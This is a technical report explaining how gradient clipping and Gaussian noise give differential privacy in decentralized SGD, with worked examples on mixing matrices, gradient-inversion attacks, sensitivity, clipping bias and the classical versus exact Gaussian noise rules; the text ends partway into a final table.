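# How gradient clipping and Gaussian noise make decentralized SGD differentially private, and what sets the noise scale

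## Training without a server, and what differential privacy promises

Decentralized stochastic gradient descent (decentralized SGD) lets several participants train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. For example, hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patient files could use it to train a shared diagnostic model. Each participant, or agent, holds a private dataset and its own copy of the model. The agents are the nodes of a communication graph, and an edge joins two agents that can exchange messages.

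Federated learning, a better-known related method, uses a central server to collect every participant's update and send back a combined model. The server can become a bottleneck and has access to everyone's updates, and training stops if it fails. Decentralized SGD removes the server, and each agent communicates only with its neighbours on the graph.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written as a vector x. Training adjusts x to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the data. The loss rises fastest in the direction of its gradient g, so the agent moves x a small step the opposite way. "Stochastic" means the agent computes g on a small random batch of its records, since using all of them at every step would be slow.

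Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, break a round into local training, communication and aggregation. Agent i first takes a gradient step with learning rate η, which gives an intermediate model y_i:

y_i = x_i − η g_i

It then sends y_i to its neighbours and receives theirs. Finally it replaces its model with a weighted average of what it received and its own y_i:

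new x_i = Σ_j ω_ij y_j

Agent i gives agent j's model the mixing weight ω_ij, which is zero when the two agents are not neighbours. These weights form the mixing matrix W.

Suppose three agents sit on a line, 1–2–3, so that agents 1 and 3 have no direct link. The model is a single number, all three start at 1.0, and η = 0.1. Their local gradients are 4, 1 and −5. After the local step they hold 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Let W be:

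| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| agent 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Agent 1 now computes 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.7. Agent 2 gets 1.0 and agent 3 gets 1.3. The models have moved closer together, and their mean is still 1.0.

The mean does not change because W is doubly stochastic, meaning that every row and column sums to 1. The row sums make each agent's new model a weighted average. The column sums give each y_j a total weight of 1 across the network, so no agent's data influences the common model more than another's. Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, also assume that W is symmetric, which is standard in convergence proofs.

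Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD*, distinguish the scheme above from a variant in which agents average their old models first and then apply their own gradients. The two converge in much the same way, but in the variant a gradient reaches the neighbours one round later.

### The graph and the spectral gap

This report refers often to two graphs. In a ring, each agent has exactly two neighbours. In a fully connected graph, every agent communicates with every other, and with equal weights all agents hold the same model after one averaging step. Pasquini and colleagues note that this case is equivalent to ordinary federated averaging if every participant takes one local step per round.

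The spectral gap is the usual measure of how quickly averaging spreads information. The largest eigenvalue of W is always 1. Let λ be the largest absolute value among the remaining eigenvalues. Each averaging step multiplies the agents' disagreement by at most λ, and the gap is 1 − λ. Takezawa and colleagues use 1 − λ² instead, so gaps reported in different papers may differ for the same W. In the three-agent line, λ is 2/3.

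*A Decentralized Parallel Algorithm for Training Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) gives λ = 1/3 + (2/3) cos(2π/n) for a ring of n ≥ 4 agents that weight themselves and both neighbours equally. The ring entries below use this formula. The last column gives the number of averaging steps, with no new gradients, needed to shrink the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement to a tenth of its initial size.

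| Graph | λ | Spectral gap | Averaging steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 6 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.873 | 0.127 | 17 |
| Ring of 100 | 0.9987 | 0.0013 | about 1,750 |
| Fully connected, equal weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A ring with ten times as many agents has a gap roughly a hundred times smaller, which agrees with the rule for rings in *Moshpit SGD* (2021) that 1/gap grows as n².

Training can still be fast when the gap is small. In many experiments, the graph hardly mattered when the agents' datasets were similar, even though older convergence bounds predict that a ring should do badly. Takezawa and colleagues explain much of this mismatch with a bound that uses all the eigenvalues of W instead of λ alone. The choice of graph does affect training when the datasets differ a lot.

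### What the messages give away

Each agent keeps its raw records, but every message it sends depends on them. In the example, agent 1 receives 0.9 from agent 2. Agent 1 knows that everyone started at 1.0 and that η is 0.1, so it can calculate agent 2's gradient exactly: (1.0 − 0.9)/0.1 = 1. In later rounds, agent 1 may not know agent 2's starting value, which makes the inferred gradient less certain.

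A gradient can be enough to reconstruct the data behind it. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack on networks whose first layer is fully connected and whose neurons output zero unless their input is positive. If only one record x in the batch activates a given neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, for some number c. Dividing the first by the second gives x. The attacker then subtracts x's contribution from the whole gradient. This often leaves another neuron with only one active record, so the attacker can repeat the process. An observer who only watched honest training recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The experiments used server-based training, but a neighbour who has worked out an agent's gradient can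 do the same calculation.

Pasquini and colleagues' main argument against decentralization as a privacy measure is that removing the server lets every agent see individual updates that only the server could see before.

An agent's gradient can leak even to agents it isn't connected to on the graph. Agent 1 never receives a message from agent 3, but in the next round agent 2 sends agent 1 its new model, 1.0, minus 0.1 times a fresh gradient. If that gradient is still about 1, the message is about 0.9. Agent 1 adds back the 0.1, multiplies by 3 to get the sum of all three intermediate models, and subtracts the two it knows, 0.6 and 0.9. That leaves 1.5, so agent 3's gradient was −5.

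*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into a general attack. The attack treats each message as a linear equation whose unknowns are the other agents' gradients and whose coefficients come from W, then solves the system by least squares. On a line of 31 agents, with the attacker at one end, it reconstructed recognizable images from agents up to 28 steps away. The conditions favoured the attacker, because each agent held one image, the attacker knew W, the learning rate was tiny, and the attack began near convergence, when gradients barely change from round to round. The experiment shows that distance alone does not guarantee privacy, but it does not measure how often such an attack would work against agents with large datasets.

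Secure aggregation hides agents' individual messages and reveals only their weighted sum. It fails if a curious agent has only one neighbour outside its coalition, because the coalition can subtract its own contributions from the sum, leaving only that neighbour's. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies harder cases, in which colluding agents see several different sums but know neither the honest agents' models nor the weights. With 10 agents, 20 edges and 60% of the agents colluding, its method produced a candidate list containing all the true weight vectors in 98 of 100 trials. The list averaged about 1,500 vectors, so the colluders still had to narrow it down, and such a large coalition is a strong assumption. But some wrong candidates also led to recognizable training images.

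### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy bounds what any observer can learn about one record from what the agents release, whatever attack the observer uses. Agents randomize their releases to achieve this.

Call two datasets adjacent if they differ in one unit of data, in a sense that the next subsection makes exact. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set O of possible outputs,

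Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

In decentralized training, the output has to include more than the final model. *Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction* (Fan, Luo and Zhang, 2026) applies the definition to the complete transcript of messages over all edges and rounds. Other trust models (assumptions about what an observer sees) lead to other choices of output.

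The number ε limits the factor by which one record can raise the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record makes no difference. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an outcome with probability 1% without the record has probability at most 2.7% with it, plus δ. The number δ is an extra allowance that stays the same however unlikely the outcome is. A procedure that picks one of N records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, because replacing one record changes the output distribution by at most 1/N. A sensible δ is therefore far below 1/N.

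The definition can also be read as a limit on an observer who must guess from the output whether the data were D or D′, a view that *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) develops. The observer can raise a false alarm or miss a true case, and differential privacy limits how rare both errors can be at once. If the observer accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting a true case is at most about 2.7% at ε = 1 and about 55% at ε = 4. Fan and colleagues ran their private image-classification experiments at ε = 4, 6 and 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the bound allows almost certain detection at the same false-alarm rate. The guarantee is therefore weak at ε = 8, although real attackers may do much worse than the bound allows.

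Differential privacy is also preserved under post-processing, a property that decentralized SGD relies on heavily. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is f(M(D)) for any computation f that does not use the data again. For a fixed function f, the event "f(M(D)) lands in S" is the same as the event "M(D) lands in the set of outputs that f maps into S", and the definition already covers every set of outputs. If f is randomized, the same argument holds for each value of its randomness.

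A neighbour can average private messages, store them or run a gradient-inversion attack on them, and the privacy bound still holds. But each new gradient adds to the privacy loss, because the agent computes it from its records again.

### Which datasets count as adjacent

The privacy guarantee depends on which pairs D and D′ the inequality covers. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this choice the *unit of privacy* in its glossary. In decentralized learning, D consists of all the agents' local datasets, and three rules for choosing the pairs are common.

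- **Replace one record.** One agent swaps one record for another, and everything else stays fixed. Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, use this rule.
- **Add or remove one record.** One agent's dataset gains or loses a record, as in Fan and colleagues' definition. This fits the case of a person who opts out of training, as *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) notes, though it is slightly awkward in that the two datasets have different sizes.
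- **Change one user's whole dataset.** All the records of one user change together. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) defines both a replacement version and an add-or-remove version. If each agent is one person's phone, the unit is everything on that phone.

The strength of a guarantee at a given ε depends on whether it covers adding or removing a record, or replacing one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so we can apply the add-or-remove bound twice. An (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing a record therefore implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacing one. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) mentions this doubling of ε, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls a replacement guarantee roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee at the same ε.

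In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and Jälkö (2025) showed this difference in practice with attacks that try to tell which of two versions of a record was used in training. The leakage they measured was inconsistent with the ε reported under add-or-remove adjacency but consistent with the ε computed for substitution. The substitution ε is the relevant one when the secret is a value inside the record, such as a diagnosis, rather than the person's presence in the dataset.

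Converting a record-level guarantee to a user-level one weakens it far more. For a user with 100 records, applying the record-level bound once per record raises ε from 1 to 100, which guarantees practically no privacy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that such conversions can be loose and that guarantees for different privacy units are generally not comparable.

### Clip, add noise, send, average

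With no trusted server to add noise on everyone's behalf, each agent has to protect its own messages before they leave. Bellet and colleagues give the basic algorithm, which changes the plain round in only two places:

1. **Clip.** Agent i computes its gradient and, if the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold C, scales it down to norm C.
2. **Add noise.** It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the clipped gradient, then takes its local step with the result.
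3. **Send.** It sends the intermediate model y_i to its neighbours and receives theirs.
4. **Average.** It combines these models using the weights in W.

The fourth step uses only models that already contain noise, so by the post-processing property it causes no further privacy loss. The first two steps provide the protection. Clipping limits how far one record can move the gradient, which is called the sensitivity, and σ must be large enough to mask a change of that size.

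## Clipping: how a bound on each gradient limits what one record can change

For a function f that turns a dataset into a vector, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DPDL*, define the sensitivity as

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of a vector and the maximum runs over all adjacent pairs D and D′. "All" includes records that nobody in the network holds. An agent therefore can't measure its own largest gradient and use that as the bound, because a different record could have produced a larger one.

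Raw gradients are often unbounded. Suppose the model is a single number x and its loss on a record r is ½(x − r)². The gradient is x − r, which grows without limit as r moves away from x. *Convergence and Privacy of Decentralized Nonconvex Optimization With Gradient Clipping* (Li and Chi, 2025) gives quadratic losses as its example of why bounded gradients are rare in practice. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that assuming a bound also conflicts with strong convexity. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, so its gradient keeps growing with distance from the minimum.

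### The clipping rule

Since the loss does not supply a bound, the agent imposes one:

clip_C(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Clipping leaves gradients with norm at most C unchanged and scales larger ones down to norm C, keeping their direction. With C = 2, the gradient (3, 4) has norm 5, so the agent divides it by 2.5 and gets (1.2, 1.6).

Li and Chi use a smooth variant, g · C/(C + ‖g‖), which shrinks every gradient. For example, it halves a gradient of norm C. The result always has norm less than C, so the sensitivity bounds below also hold for this variant.

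### From the threshold to the sensitivity

An agent clips the gradient of each record in a batch to norm at most C, then sums the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one record changes the sum by a vector of norm at most C, so the sum has sensitivity C under add-or-remove adjacency. *SMA-DP* (2026) proves this as a lemma for a fixed model and a fixed choice of batch.

Replacing a record replaces one clipped gradient u in the sum with another, v. By the triangle inequality, ‖v − u‖ ≤ ‖v‖ + ‖u‖ ≤ 2C. The sum changes by the full 2C when both gradients have norm C and point in opposite directions. Dividing the sum by the batch size B also divides the sensitivity by B, which gives C/B for adding or removing a record and 2C/B for replacing one. *Privacy-Aligned Personalized Federated Learning with Compact Adaptation and Variable-Length Gaussian Communication* (2026) derives the replacement bound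 this way.

The divisor has to be a fixed number, such as the expected batch size. Many private algorithms include each record in the batch at random, so the actual batch size varies. If we divide by the actual size, one record can change the average by up to C, however large the typical batch is. *Gradients Look Alike* (2023) gives the example of a batch with only one record, whose gradient g₁ is also the average. Adding a second record changes the average to (g₁ + g₂)/2. Fan and colleagues divide by the expected batch size. They also treat a removed record as an empty slot with zero gradient, so that the dataset's nominal size and the sampling rate stay the same.

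The argument so far doesn't cover a whole run, because a changed record would alter the model in round 1 and therefore every record's gradient in round 2. The privacy proof of Fan and colleagues handles this by holding fixed all the messages already sent. Given the same past messages, the agents' models are the same under D and D′, so only the changed record's own gradient can differ in the next round. Composition rules then add up the privacy loss across rounds.

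The learning rate η also doesn't affect the ratio of the record's influence to the noise. The agent sends x_i minus η times the noisy gradient, so η scales both by the same factor.

### Why agents clip before they average

An agent could save work by averaging the raw gradients and clipping only the average. The released vector would still have norm at most C, but this bounds the whole batch's contribution rather than one record's. *DataGuard* (2026) gives the sensitivity of this per-batch clipping as 2C, with no division by B.

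Yuan and colleagues used C = 2 and B = 216 to train on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With those values the sensitivities are:

| What the agent releases | Add or remove a record | Replace a record |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of clipped gradients | 2 | 4 |
| Average of clipped gradients | 0.0093 | 0.0185 |
| Clipped average of raw gradients | 4 | 4 |

One record can move a clipped average by 4 when the clipping bound is 2. For example, suppose a one-parameter model has 215 records whose raw gradients add up to −600. Without the 216th record, the average is −600/216 = −2.8, which clips to −2. Adding a record with gradient 1,200 changes the average to +2.8, which clips to +2. If the agent had clipped each record's gradient before averaging, that record would have contributed 2/216.

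To get the same privacy under replacement, the agent that clips the average must add 216 times as much noise. Yuan and colleagues clip per record, both for an agent's own gradients and for the cross-gradients it computes on its neighbours' models and sends back to those neighbours. DP-CGA, one of the methods they compare against, clips the batch average, so some of the difference in performance may come from the clipping rather than from how each method combines gradients.

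The factor of 2 between the adjacency rules is easy to overlook. *Differentially Private Decentralized Deep Learning with Consensus Algorithms* (Bayrooti, Gao and Prorok, 2023) defines adjacency by replacement, which gives a sensitivity of 2C, but scales its noise to C. Its noise multiplier relative to that sensitivity is therefore half the stated value. Its ε makes more sense as an add-or-remove guarantee, which is what the usual calculation for randomly sampled batches assumes.

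Per-record clipping takes more computation because the agent needs a separate gradient for every record. As a compromise, *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proposes splitting the dataset into fixed mini-sets and clipping each mini-set's gradient as one unit. With mini-sets of 8, a batch of 216 records contains 27 units, and the average over them has a replacement sensitivity of 4/27 = 0.148, eight times the per-record figure. Averaging also shortens gradients, so the agent can lower C. If the gradients scatter randomly around zero, averaging 8 of them divides the typical norm by √8, or about 2.8, which offsets only part of the eightfold increase in sensitivity.

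### The bias that clipping introduces

Clipping changes the gradient that the agent follows and can even reverse its direction. Suppose four records have gradients 5, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5. Clipping with C = 1 reduces the 5 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the mean becomes −0.5 and the agent steps the wrong way.

Training for longer does not fix this. Take the loss ½(x − r)² again, with nine records at r = 0 and one at r = 10. The best x is the mean, 1. With a small C, each of the nine records contributes a gradient of x, while the outlier's gradient is clipped to −C. The gradients cancel when 9x = C, so with C = 1 training settles at about 0.11. This error arises because clipping limits the outlier's influence on the model, which is its purpose.

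Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large the bias can get on a single machine. Let s be the typical distance between one record's gradient and the mean gradient (they write σ, which here already stands for the noise scale). Using a similar construction, with a rare record far from the rest, they proved that clipped SGD can end up at a point where the true gradient still has norm of the order of

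min(s, s²/C).

They also proved a matching upper bound, which shows that clipped SGD reaches that level with a small enough learning rate and enough rounds, but isn't guaranteed to get below it. In their experiments, lowering the learning rate brought unclipped SGD closer to the optimum but did not help clipped SGD. Larger batches don't remove the bias from private SGD either, because clipping happens before averaging.

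The bias disappears if the gradients scatter symmetrically around their mean, because the errors cancel and the average keeps its direction. Clipping the exact gradient over the whole dataset is also harmless in the end, because it preserves the direction, and near an optimum the gradient is short enough not to be clipped. Private training would need more noise to use this second approach, because a clipped average has a sensitivity of 2C.

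### Agents with different data

In decentralized training, the bias can appear even when every agent uses all its records in every round. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) restates a two-agent example from earlier work. One agent has the loss ½(x − 3)² and the other ½(x + 3)², so the best common model is x = 0. The gradients are x − 3 and x + 3. When x is between −2 and 2, the first gradient is −1 or lower and the second is 1 or higher, so with C = 1 they clip to −1 and 1. The clipped gradients average to zero, so a model that starts at x = 2 stays there instead of moving toward 0.

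Islamov and colleagues consider training with a server, but the same problem occurs when agents communicate over a graph. Mixing preserves the mean of the agents' models, and two local steps of equal length in opposite directions leave that mean unchanged. An agent also can't detect the problem locally. Each participant clips without access to the global gradient, which can change the direction of the combined update (*Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, 2026).

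One remedy is error feedback. Each agent keeps a running estimate of its gradient, clips the *difference* between its new gradient and the estimate, and adds the clipped difference to the estimate. At x = 2 in the example, the second agent's gradient is 5. If the model stayed fixed, the agent's estimate would climb from 0 to 5 in five rounds, leaving no difference to clip. Islamov and colleagues proved that the plain version can fail when gradients come from random batches. They fixed this by adding two momentum averages (running averages over past rounds), one at each client to smooth out sampling noise and one at the server to damp the privacy noise. Their convergence proof allows the clients' data to differ arbitrarily, but it relies on a server to combine the clipped differences.

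### Choosing C

For a fixed level of privacy, the noise scale is a fixed multiple of the sensitivity, and the sensitivity is proportional to C. Doubling C therefore doubles the noise on every coordinate, a proportionality that *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) spells out for standard private SGD. In the ten-record example, the trade looks like this:

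| C | Where training settles without noise | Error | Noise relative to C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 9 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0 | 18 |

Above C = 9, no gradients are clipped at the optimum, so raising the threshold only adds noise. Once C is below the norm of nearly every gradient, lowering it further shrinks the signal along with the noise, so the agent takes smaller steps in a direction that is just as noisy.

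In the bounds of Koloskova and colleagues, too, the bias falls as s²/C once C is large, while the terms for privacy noise grow with C. The best threshold balances the two and depends on the spread of the gradients, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice people try a few values. Yuan and colleagues used 2 for MNIST and 3 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, while Fan and colleagues used 1 for CIFAR-10 with a different network. Some methods lower C during training as the gradients shrink.

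Changing the optimizer removes at most part of the problem. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, studied optimizers such as Muon, whose step does not change when the whole gradient is rescaled. They showed that the average clipped gradient is the true gradient times some positive factor, plus a remainder. The factor does not affect the step, but the remainder is still of order min(s, s²/C) relative to the rescaled gradient, so the convergence bound for these optimizers has the same kind of floor as the one for clipped SGD.

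### What theory guarantees on a graph

Many convergence proofs for private SGD avoid the bias by assuming that gradients never exceed C, and *Smoothed Normalization for Efficient Distributed Private Optimization* (2025) criticizes the field for this. Li and Chi offer one of the few analyses that allow active clipping on a graph. In the private version of their algorithm, PORTER, each agent clips per record, adds noise, and exchanges compressed messages with its neighbours. The noise scale for batches of one record is

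σ = C √(T log(1/δ)) / (mε),

where T is the number of rounds and m is the number of records each agent holds. Later sections explain the other factors. What matters here is that σ is proportional to C, and that the privacy guarantee holds whether or not the raw gradients have a bound.

Li and Chi prove that the error falls towards zero as each agent's dataset grows if no gradient exceeds C. Without that assumption, their bound on the gradient norm stays at least on the order of s, the spread of gradients within an agent's data. They prove this bound using a threshold of at least 24s, which is large and therefore requires a lot of noise. For ordinary clipping on a single machine, the formula s²/C would give a bias of around s/24 when C = 24s, so the floor in the decentralized bound may be partly a result of the proof method.

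The theorem also limits how different the agents can be. Each agent's gradient may differ from the global gradient by at most one twelfth of the global gradient's norm. At the optimum the global gradient is zero, so every agent's own gradient must be zero there too, which means the agents must already agree on the best model. The two agents with losses ½(x − 3)² and ½(x + 3)² meet the condition only when x is at least 36 away from the optimum, but the stalling happens within 2 of it. Li and Chi's experiments shuffled the data before dividing it evenly among 10 agents, so they did not test agents with very different data either. The theorem improves on assuming bounded gradients, but it gives little assurance to agents such as hospitals with very different patients.

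### Lowering the sensitivity itself

So far the only way to reduce the sensitivity at a given batch size has been to lower C and accept more bias. Fan and colleagues' algorithm, PRDO (Private Recursive Decentralized Optimization), separately clips the change in a record's gradient from one round to the next, at a much lower threshold. This change is usually small even when the gradient is large, because the model moves only a little between rounds.

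In round t, an agent computes two averages over the same batch. The first, g_t, averages the records' gradients at the current model, each clipped at C_g. The second, d_t, averages the change in each record's gradient since the previous model, clipped at C_Δ. The agent then updates its search direction v:

v_t = (1 − γ) v_{t−1} + γ g_t + (1 − γ) d_t + γ ξ_t

Here ξ_t is Gaussian noise and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The old direction v_{t−1} already contains noise, so reusing it is post-processing. Only γ g_t + (1 − γ) d_t touches the data afresh. Adding or removing one record changes g_t by at most C_g/B and d_t by at most C_Δ/B, so the sensitivity is at most

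Δ = [γ C_g + (1 − γ) C_Δ] / B.

With γ = 1 this is the usual C_g/B. Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs used C_g = 1, C_Δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, which makes the bracket 0.051. With the same noise multiplier, the noise added to v in each round can therefore be about 20 times smaller than with γ = 1. The total noise in v falls only to roughly a sixth of its level for γ = 1, because v keeps 95% of the previous round's noise.

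Ordinary momentum has nearly the same effect. If an agent keeps 95% of its old direction and adds 5% of a fresh clipped gradient, the bracket is 0.050. PRDO's bracket is about 2% higher, but its term d_t corrects the old direction for the model's movement since the last round, which plain momentum does not do. This is consistent with the small accuracy gains Fan and colleagues measured over methods with momentum.

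Their convergence theorem assumes that clipping never activates, so in every round each record's gradient must be within C_g and its change within C_Δ. To show that this can happen, they construct a loss a·x + α log cosh x, where a differs between records but never exceeds A in size. Its gradient is a + α tanh x. Since a does not depend on x, it cancels when the agent subtracts the old gradient from the new one, leaving a change of at most 2α. With A = 1 and α = γ = 0.05, the bracket falls from 1.05 to about 0.15.

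A neural network has no such guaranteed bound, and Fan and colleagues leave active clipping to future work. The privacy guarantee doesn't need the assumption, since clipping enforces both thresholds for any gradients. But if clipping at C_Δ cuts off real changes in the gradient, v lags behind the true gradient and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

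## The Gaussian mechanism: the noise needed for one release

After an agent clips its gradients, the vector it is about to release has a known sensitivity Δ. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of that vector. The required ratio σ/Δ depends on the chosen ε and δ. The calculation below covers one release from a fixed batch. Training repeats the release every round, and the privacy loss adds up.

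### The privacy loss of one output

Suppose the vector before noise is a under dataset D and a′ under the adjacent dataset D′. If the data are D, the agent releases y = a + σξ, where ξ has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. An observer who knows both a and a′ can compare how likely y is under each dataset. The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

L(y) = ln [ p_D(y) / p_D′(y) ]

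If L = 0, the output is equally likely under both datasets. If L = 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely under D as under the other dataset. If L is negative, the output is more likely under the other dataset, so an observer would favor the wrong one.

The Gaussian density at y is proportional to exp(−‖y − a‖²/(2σ²)), so the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference of squared distances:

L(y) = (‖y − a′‖² − ‖y − a‖²) / (2σ²)

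Let v = a − a′. Then y − a = σξ and y − a′ = σξ + v. After expanding the squares, most terms cancel:

L = ‖v‖²/(2σ²) + (v·ξ)/σ

The first term is a fixed number. The second contains v·ξ, which is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖v‖². In the worst case ‖v‖ = Δ, so L is Gaussian with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ². Steinke (2022) derives the same result for a single number in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*.

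The distribution of the privacy loss depends only on the ratio μ = Δ/σ. The loss has mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. If σ = 4Δ, for example, the mean is about 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A typical output is then almost equally likely under either dataset, and a loss of 1 is almost four standard deviations above the mean.

### Where δ comes from

Because L is Gaussian, it has no upper limit and exceeds any given ε with nonzero probability, however much noise the agent adds. The Gaussian mechanism therefore cannot achieve δ = 0.

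A simple argument turns that probability into a valid δ. Call an output bad if L > ε. For any set O of outputs, the part of O without bad outputs has probability at most e^ε times its probability under D′. The bad outputs add at most Pr[L > ε]. The definition of differential privacy therefore holds with

δ = Pr[L > ε] = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is at most t.

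This δ is larger than necessary because it counts an output with L slightly above ε as a complete failure of privacy. Steinke also gives the exact value, which is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)). A bad output's weight in this average is close to 0 if L is just above ε and close to 1 if L is far above it. Ted's blog post *The privacy loss random variable* compares the two values of δ for a count of 1,000 or 1,001 people with noise of variance 3. At ε = ln 3, the probability of a bad output is about 5%, but the exact δ is about 1%.

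### The classical rule

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the best-known rule for choosing the noise:

σ ≥ Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε < 1

At ε = 1, the edge of the rule's range, and δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is √(2 ln 125,000) = 4.84, so the rule gives σ = 4.84Δ.

Its proof uses the simple argument above but replaces the exact Gaussian tail probability with a formula that overestimates it. *A closed form scale bound for the (ε, δ)-differentially private Gaussian Mechanism* (Vinterbo, 2020) keeps the argument but computes the upper tail exactly, which gives 4.38Δ in this example. The remaining excess comes from counting the full probability of the bad outputs toward δ.

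### The exact rule

To remove that excess, we need the set O that comes closest to breaking the definition. An output with L > ε increases Pr[M(D) ∈ O] − e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O], and no other output does. The worst O is therefore exactly the set of bad outputs. If the data are D′, the same log-ratio has mean −μ²/2 instead of μ²/2, with the same variance. Subtracting the two tail probabilities gives the condition

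Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ) ≤ δ, with μ = Δ/σ.

In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Balle and Wang (2018) proved that a Gaussian release is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if this condition holds. They call their method the analytic Gaussian mechanism. The condition has no closed-form solution for σ, but its left side falls as σ grows, so binary search can find the smallest valid σ.

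At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the required noise is σ = 3.73Δ, which agrees with the figure in Ted's *The magic of Gaussian noise*. With μ = 1/3.73 = 0.268, the first term is 1.616 × 10⁻⁴ and the second is 1.516 × 10⁻⁴, so their difference is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, matching the target δ. The simple argument gives the first term alone as δ, which is 16 times too large.

The classical rule makes the noise's standard deviation 30% larger than necessary here, and its variance 69% larger. An agent that follows it gets δ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1. The exact rule is optimal only among Gaussian noises, and another distribution might do better.

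### What goes wrong at large ε

Many papers state the classical rule without its condition on ε. The table compares the two rules at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Classical σ/Δ | Exact σ/Δ | μ at the exact σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.4 | 30.7 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 9.69 | 7.03 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | 0.268 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 0.925 |
| 8 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

Between ε = 1 and ε = 8 the classical rule still gives enough noise, although its proof does not cover that range. At ε = 10 it gives too little. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) puts the crossover at ε = 8.43 for this δ. It also proves that any rule that multiplies Δ/ε by a function of δ gives too little noise once ε is large enough.

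The failure comes from the mean of the privacy loss. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/ε, then μ grows in proportion to ε, and the mean loss μ²/2 grows as ε², so it exceeds ε once ε is large enough. Keeping the mean at or below ε requires σ ≥ Δ/√(2ε). Balle and Wang proved that this much noise is necessary for large ε at any practical δ, so σ can shrink no faster than 1/√ε in that range.

Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used the classical rule, or a slightly noisier 2006 version, where it does not hold. The shortfall in noise was often small. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, for instance, the noise was 0.311Δ when 0.350Δ was needed. But for another entry, with ε = 31.62 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the classical noise gives a mean loss of 26.5, and the exact condition gives a true δ of about 0.2, 2,000 times the stated value.

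The mistake is easier to miss when someone fixes σ and solves the classical rule for ε, a pitfall that Vinterbo points out, because the formula gives a value even when that value is outside the valid range. For σ = Δ/2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 9.7, while the true ε is 10.0. Vinterbo also gives a closed formula for σ that is safe for every ε. In the ε = 1 example, it gives σ = 4.61Δ, which is still more noise than the exact rule requires.

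### The noise an agent actually adds

The agent now multiplies by the sensitivities from the previous section. With C = 2, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise scales are:

| What the agent releases | Adjacency | Δ | Exact σ | Classical σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
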